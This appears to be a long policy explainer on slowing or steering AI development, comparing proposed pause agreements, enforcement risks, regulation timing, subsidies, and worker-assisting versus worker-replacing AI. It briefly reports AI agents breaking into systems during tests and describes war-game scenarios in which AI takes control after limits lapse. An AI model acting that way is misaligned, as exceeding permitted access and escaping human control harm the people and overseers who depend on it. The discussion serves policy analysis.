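Kokotajlo thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions, and that Plan A would reduce the chance of total catastrophe to about 15%. By those numbers, about 78% of people alive today would benefit if there were a ten-year delay, compared with less than 50% without one. So somebody could accept Bostrom's way of counting and still support Plan A. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence is and whether ten years would make it much safer.

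Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, people should develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also deliberately counts only people alive now. If future generations count too, human extinction is a far greater loss, and even a small reduction in risk could justify a much longer delay.

Waiting would also reduce economic growth. If AI would otherwise raise growth from 2% to 5% a year, a ten-year delay would leave the economy of 2050 about 25% smaller than it could have been, and a halt until 2050 would leave it 50% smaller. If AI would only raise growth from 2.5% to 3.5%, a ten-year delay would leave it about 9% smaller. These figures overstate the loss because they assume that a delay prevents all the extra growth, even though firms have hardly begun to reorganise around the AI they already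 have. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, its effects over 20 years would be as large as those of the internet.

Alexander expects Plan A to bring the benefits of AI sooner than most critics imagine. Even in what he calls the slow world, he says, somebody who hopes for a cancer cure by 2050 would get one by 2035. This assumes that AI is about to become extremely powerful, and he accepts that he is "wrong about everything" if it isn't. In that case, Plan A's ban on rapid self-improvement might hold back little progress, because there would be little for it to prevent. MIRI's cap would hold back more, because it would immediately stop companies from training larger versions of ordinary models.

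### What happens when the limits end?

Few international agreements last forever, and a slowdown could leave the world in more danger if the agreement behind it ended. Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centres while governments held back progress on algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. If the deal failed, companies would have far more compute to improve AI. Kokotajlo accepts that developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month from it in 2033.

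Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, would rather stop the construction of new data centres and let algorithms improve. If an agreement to do this ended, progress would speed up less suddenly because companies would need time to build more data centres. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that others share his concern about a sudden speed-up.

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson's alternative is reasonable but prefers his own, for three reasons. Algorithmic progress is harder to reverse than a build-up of chips, because a government can destroy a data centre but can't make researchers forget an algorithm. New kinds of algorithm may also make existing safety methods ineffective, whereas more chips mostly let companies run more of what they already understand. Finally, a safe design might need ten times as much compute as a dangerous one, which a world with plenty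 of chips could supply. The first reason depends on governments being willing to destroy the data centres. If they aren't, Davidson's version seems safer.

The AI Futures Project has seen something like this happen in role-playing exercises. It has run about 100, and about ten began with a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of those, the players limited compute without requiring companies to publish their research. They made little progress on safety, and after a new American administration removed the limits, AI developed very quickly and took control. The exercises show what the players considered plausible, not how likely it is, but a change of government is an ordinary risk for any policy that must last ten years.

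MIRI's draft would face a similar problem if companies kept adding chips to monitored data centres, although its restrictions on research should leave fewer new algorithms ready to use. Scher and colleagues considered also dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, but decided that strong monitoring would probably be enough. With the chips and factories gone, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

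### Could enforcement lead to tyranny?

To enforce either proposal, governments would need considerable new powers. They would know where all the important chips were and decide which models companies could train. Under MIRI's draft, they would also track the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the restricted research. A government could misuse these powers to suppress its opponents.

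MIRI's researchers acknowledge the danger but think that continuing on the current path is more dangerous. They estimate that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it, with very little public oversight. To limit abuse of the new powers, the researchers would define them narrowly and share control of them among countries.

Kokotajlo argues that Plan A would spread power. A company that is six months ahead could gain an overwhelming advantage if its AI were rapidly improving itself, but not if progress were slow enough for rivals to catch up. Companies would also have to publish how they trained their models, which would make it harder for a president or an executive to give a model secret loyalties. He suggests that in the United States, a committee of Congress or a body like the Supreme Court should oversee the president's decisions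 about AI.

None of this would help much if a government stopped respecting those limits. In one of the role-playing exercises, developers made AI safe, but the American president used it to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may still think the new powers are worth the risk, because the alternative could give a few people even more control. People who expect AI to develop slowly have much less reason to accept them.

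## Can rules and incentives shape how AI is used?

People who would refuse a government the powers it needs to enforce an AI slowdown might still accept rules on how AI is used. Governments set speed limits without limiting how powerful an engine people may design, and they tax petrol without banning it. Similar measures could shape AI without halting it, but they work best when introduced at the right time, which is hard to recognise.

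### Too early to know, too late to change

When a technology is new, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are plain, people have organised their lives and businesses around it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). For example, scientists worked out only in the 1950s that car exhaust caused the smog in Los Angeles, and by then the city depended on driving.

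Slow legislatures and courts make the dilemma worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this the "pacing problem" and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had released it widely. But lawmakers can build on existing regulation. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that AI mostly changes activities that existing authorities already cover. For example, a bank that uses a model to turn down loans still has a regulator.

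*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about 40 years of regulation and finds that governments have often overcome it. They reduced pollution even from new machines, because the chemistry was familiar. Aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. Regulators could therefore add several layers of protection without knowing exactly what would fail. They had more trouble when the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, as with smartphones and teenagers, or when a single name, such as "AI", covered many different things.

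Frontier developers, like nuclear operators, are few and work at large sites, while everyday use of AI is more like the use of smartphones. The dilemma should therefore be easier to overcome when regulating how frontier models are built than when regulating how millions of people use them. However, strict rules for AI developers have powerful opponents, which strict rules for airlines did not.

Collingridge preferred choices that people could easily reverse once they knew more, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For example, a hospital that keeps enough staff who can read scans can stop using a faulty AI system within a day, but it has to keep paying for skills it seldom needs.

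### Building the protection first

Governments can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it would mean funding vaccines, sensors and protective gear while holding back work that would help someone make a weapon. Bostrom thought governments probably could not prevent a feasible technology with a large market, but might influence when it arrived.

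In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI and biotechnology. They would favour technologies that defend against a danger, make a risky technology safer, or replace it. For AI, these might be software that repairs security flaws, methods for making models behave as intended, and specialised systems that can do only one scientific job. They accept that the approach works only if somebody can predict a technology's effects and influence its timing, which they think is possible in some cases.

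The predictions can be controversial. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help with other dangers and people would have to face its dangers eventually. Many people who worry about AI today would put it at the top of the list of technologies to delay.

The same technology can also be both protective and dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a tool that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Developers can give defenders a head start, as OpenAI did when it reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave flaws unrepaired for years, because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. With a six-month head start,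 a cloud company that installs repairs overnight would be well protected, but a water company that takes two years would still have unrepaired flaws when attackers got the tool.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that defence probably could not be enough on its own, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but vaccines and software repairs are worth having even if they stop only some attacks.

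### How prices steer invention

Governments can also let inventors choose their own projects but change which ones are profitable. Economists call the resulting shift in innovation directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use "dirty" or "clean" technology, in which researchers work on whichever is more profitable. If the two are close substitutes, research on the more advanced technology is usually more profitable, so a dirty technology with a head start attracts the research that keeps it ahead.

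A simplified example shows why a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. Suppose a dirty technology is twice as productive as a clean one, and whichever one researchers work on improves by 5% a year. Without a subsidy, they all work on the dirty technology and the gap keeps growing. If a subsidy moves them all to the clean technology, it catches up in about 14 years, and after that they have no reason to go back. If the government waits ten years to introduce the subsidy, the dirty technology will be more than three times as productive by then, and catching up will take about 24 years.

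This works only if buyers will readily swap one technology for the other. If they won't, the dirty technology keeps its market and the support has to continue. When the two are close enough substitutes, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation by richer countries alone might be enough to prevent an environmental disaster. If a similar result held for AI, countries could steer it without a global agreement.

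There is evidence that prices steer invention. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al.) studied car patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology, such as electric and hybrid cars, and less technology for petrol and diesel engines. Companies also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had worked on before.

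### What solar power shows

Supporters of steering AI often use clean energy as their model. According to Our World in Data, solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The price fell by about a fifth each time the total capacity ever installed doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce a price by almost 90%.

For decades, few customers would have paid for those doublings without government support. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for power. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet the demand. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

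Governments therefore helped make an expensive technology cheap, probably decades before the market alone would have. This counts against Barnett and colleagues' view that people cannot change even the order in which technologies arrive.

Drago writes that renewable energy provides close to half of the world's electricity, but that is nearer to its share of generating capacity. Renewables produce about a third of the electricity, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2025. The example of renewable energy therefore does not show that promoting one technology holds back another. Subsidies for AI that assists workers might likewise succeed without preventing companies from building AI that replaces workers.

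AI that assists workers may also be a poor substitute for AI that replaces them. Solar panels and coal plants both supply electricity, but an employer who wants to pay fewer people won't be satisfied with a tool that makes each employee more valuable. A solar panel also can't be turned into a coal plant, whereas a model that helps an accountant today might do her whole job after an update. A subsidy for AI assistants could therefore also pay for research that lets them replace workers.

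### Will AI assist workers or replace them?

Barnett and colleagues think AI will replace workers rather than assist them, whatever governments do. They compare two ways to clean rooms. In one, a person uses a better tool, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, but still has to be in the room. In the other, a humanoid robot does everything, so a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers.

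Their example leaves out the cost. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans one room an hour. If a tool that costs $2 an hour lets her clean two, each room costs $11. A robot then has to clean a room for less than $11 to replace her, instead of less than $20. Better tools can therefore delay replacement, but they can't prevent it if robots keep getting cheaper. Tools can also put people out of work without replacing anyone completely. If one cleaner with a fleet of machines could clean a hundred rooms an hour, she would count as an assisted worker, but 99 others would need other work unless people wanted many more clean rooms.

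In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe an AI tool that already helps cleaners. A start-up developed it with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It turns work orders into step-by-step prompts, suggests how to remove a grease stain, and uses a camera to check the result. They think it could be good for workers, but admit that an employer could use similar technology to watch and control its staff. They don't know which use will be more profitable.

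Their main argument for assistance is that AI makes mistakes. An assistant can be useful even if it is often wrong, whereas a replacement has to be right nearly every time. Suppose AI decides insurance claims, each mistake costs $1,000, and a person can check a claim for $20 and catch 80% of the mistakes:

| AI's error rate | Cost of mistakes per claim, without a check | Saved by the check | Worth $20? |
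|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $40 | Yes |
| 1% | $10 | $8 | No |
| 0.1% | $1 | $0.80 | No |

At an error rate of 5%, the company keeps the employee because she saves it money, but at 1% it would do better without her. This argument for assistance therefore weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the Stanford study of young workers, makes an argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that depends less on mistakes. If somebody had automated all the work of ancient Greece, he argues, people would have had plenty of pottery and no need to work, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most progress since then has come from doing new things. He also warns that people whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it much of their influence over how society shares its wealth. Barnett and colleagues could reply that machines might eventually do the new things too.

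Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give several reasons why companies might use AI to replace workers even when using it to assist them would produce more. Managers may want to weaken a union or automate the jobs of employees whose scarce skills earn them high wages. Profits can then rise even if total output falls. AI companies also specialise in automation, and many of their researchers regard AGI as the highest goal. MIT Sloan reports that companies mostly adopt AI to automate existing tasks. However, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that nobody has an authoritative estimate of the balance between replacing workers and assisting them.

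Taxes may also encourage employers to replace workers with machines. In 2020 Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at about 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, an employer pays $125 for a worker whose wages are $100 before tax, but $115.50 for a machine that does the same job and costs $110 before tax. The employer buys the machine, although it uses more resources than the worker would.

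Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that nobody can reliably tell which technologies are good for workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are ambivalent about tools that let less skilled people do expert work, because the experts may then earn less. Gans replies that education does the same, and nobody calls schools bad for workers. He also thinks they haven't shown exactly how the market fails. The difficulty of identifying which technologies help workers is a strong objection to subsidies for approved kinds of AI, since officials would have to decide which products qualified. It is a weaker objection to taxing labour and equipment more equally, which wouldn't require anyone to classify AI.

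Drago expects demand for assistance to grow as automation spreads, because people will pay for tools that keep them employable. There are more individual customers than companies, so he thinks developers of assistants could improve their products faster. But he admits the market would shrink if many people lost their incomes first, so he wants developers to start now.

Repeating studies of people working with AI for each generation of models would help settle the dispute. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, and teams did relatively well at creative tasks. If that pattern continues, the case for using AI to assist people rather than replace them will weaken as AI improves.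 If people keep adding value even to AI that outperforms them, Barnett and colleagues are probably wrong about many jobs.

Workers' share of income would give evidence about the whole economy. In American manufacturing it fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, but across the whole economy it rose over the first eight decades of the 20th century, despite extensive automation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson attribute the rise mainly to new kinds of skilled work. If AI creates enough work of that kind, the share should not fall. But such trends take decades to become clear, and by then companies may have reorganised around replacing workers.

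### Rules already on the books

Some governments have made rules without waiting for that evidence:

| Rule | How it works | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers must document models; for the largest, they must also assess serious risks and report incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk controls, records and human oversight for AI in areas such as hiring and credit | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
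| China, human-like AI services | Duties on companies that offer AI companions and similar services | 15 July 2026 |
| California, dismissals | Employers may not leave the decision to fire somebody to AI alone | 2026 |
| New York City, hiring tools | An independent audit for bias every year, with published results | Enforced since July 2023 |

The EU has the strongest powers over models themselves. The European Commission can demand information, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and Meta refused to sign. Most of these companies already had safety policies, so the law may so far have had more effect on their documentation than on their models.

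The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies and regulators more time to prepare, but it also lets employers build more of their hiring around systems that may not meet the rules. Collingridge expected this kind of dependence to make control expensive.

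The clearest change in companies' behaviour has come in China. Draft rules there would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and bring in a person if a user threatened suicide. Shortly before the final rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. This shows that rules on use can quickly lead companies to withdraw a product, but it doesn't show that users are better off.

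The ban is too recent for good evidence of its effects, since California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on automated dismissals in October 2025. New York City's experience suggests what could go wrong. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers checked had published an audit. The city's law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how many employers were breaking the law and how many didn't need an audit.

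State laws on frontier developers rely mostly on disclosure. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. These laws give outsiders information they can check, but do not directly limit what a model may do.

### If AI keeps improving

A rule requiring a person to make a decision can apply to any AI system, however capable, but following it becomes more expensive as AI improves. In the insurance example, when the AI's error rate is 5%, a compulsory check adds no cost because the company would pay for one anyway. At 1% the rule costs $12 a claim, and at 0.1% it costs $19.20. Companies then have more reason to lobby against the rule or to obey it only in form. A manager who has to approve 200 dismissals a day can't investigate any of them properly,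 and if the AI has almost always been right, she has little reason to try. The understanding between Trump and Xi about keeping people involved in military decisions has the same weakness.

Rules on use also don't address harm that occurs before anyone deploys a model, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents during tests. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model won't obey them either. Only security inside the companies or limits on development can address these dangers, so the EU's powers over the models themselves matter more here than its rules on high-risk uses.

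Rules on ordinary uses of AI will probably last longest where there is little competition, as in courts and state schools, which can also take their time adopting AI. An exporter that has to employ people for work its foreign rivals have automated may go bankrupt. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that does not.
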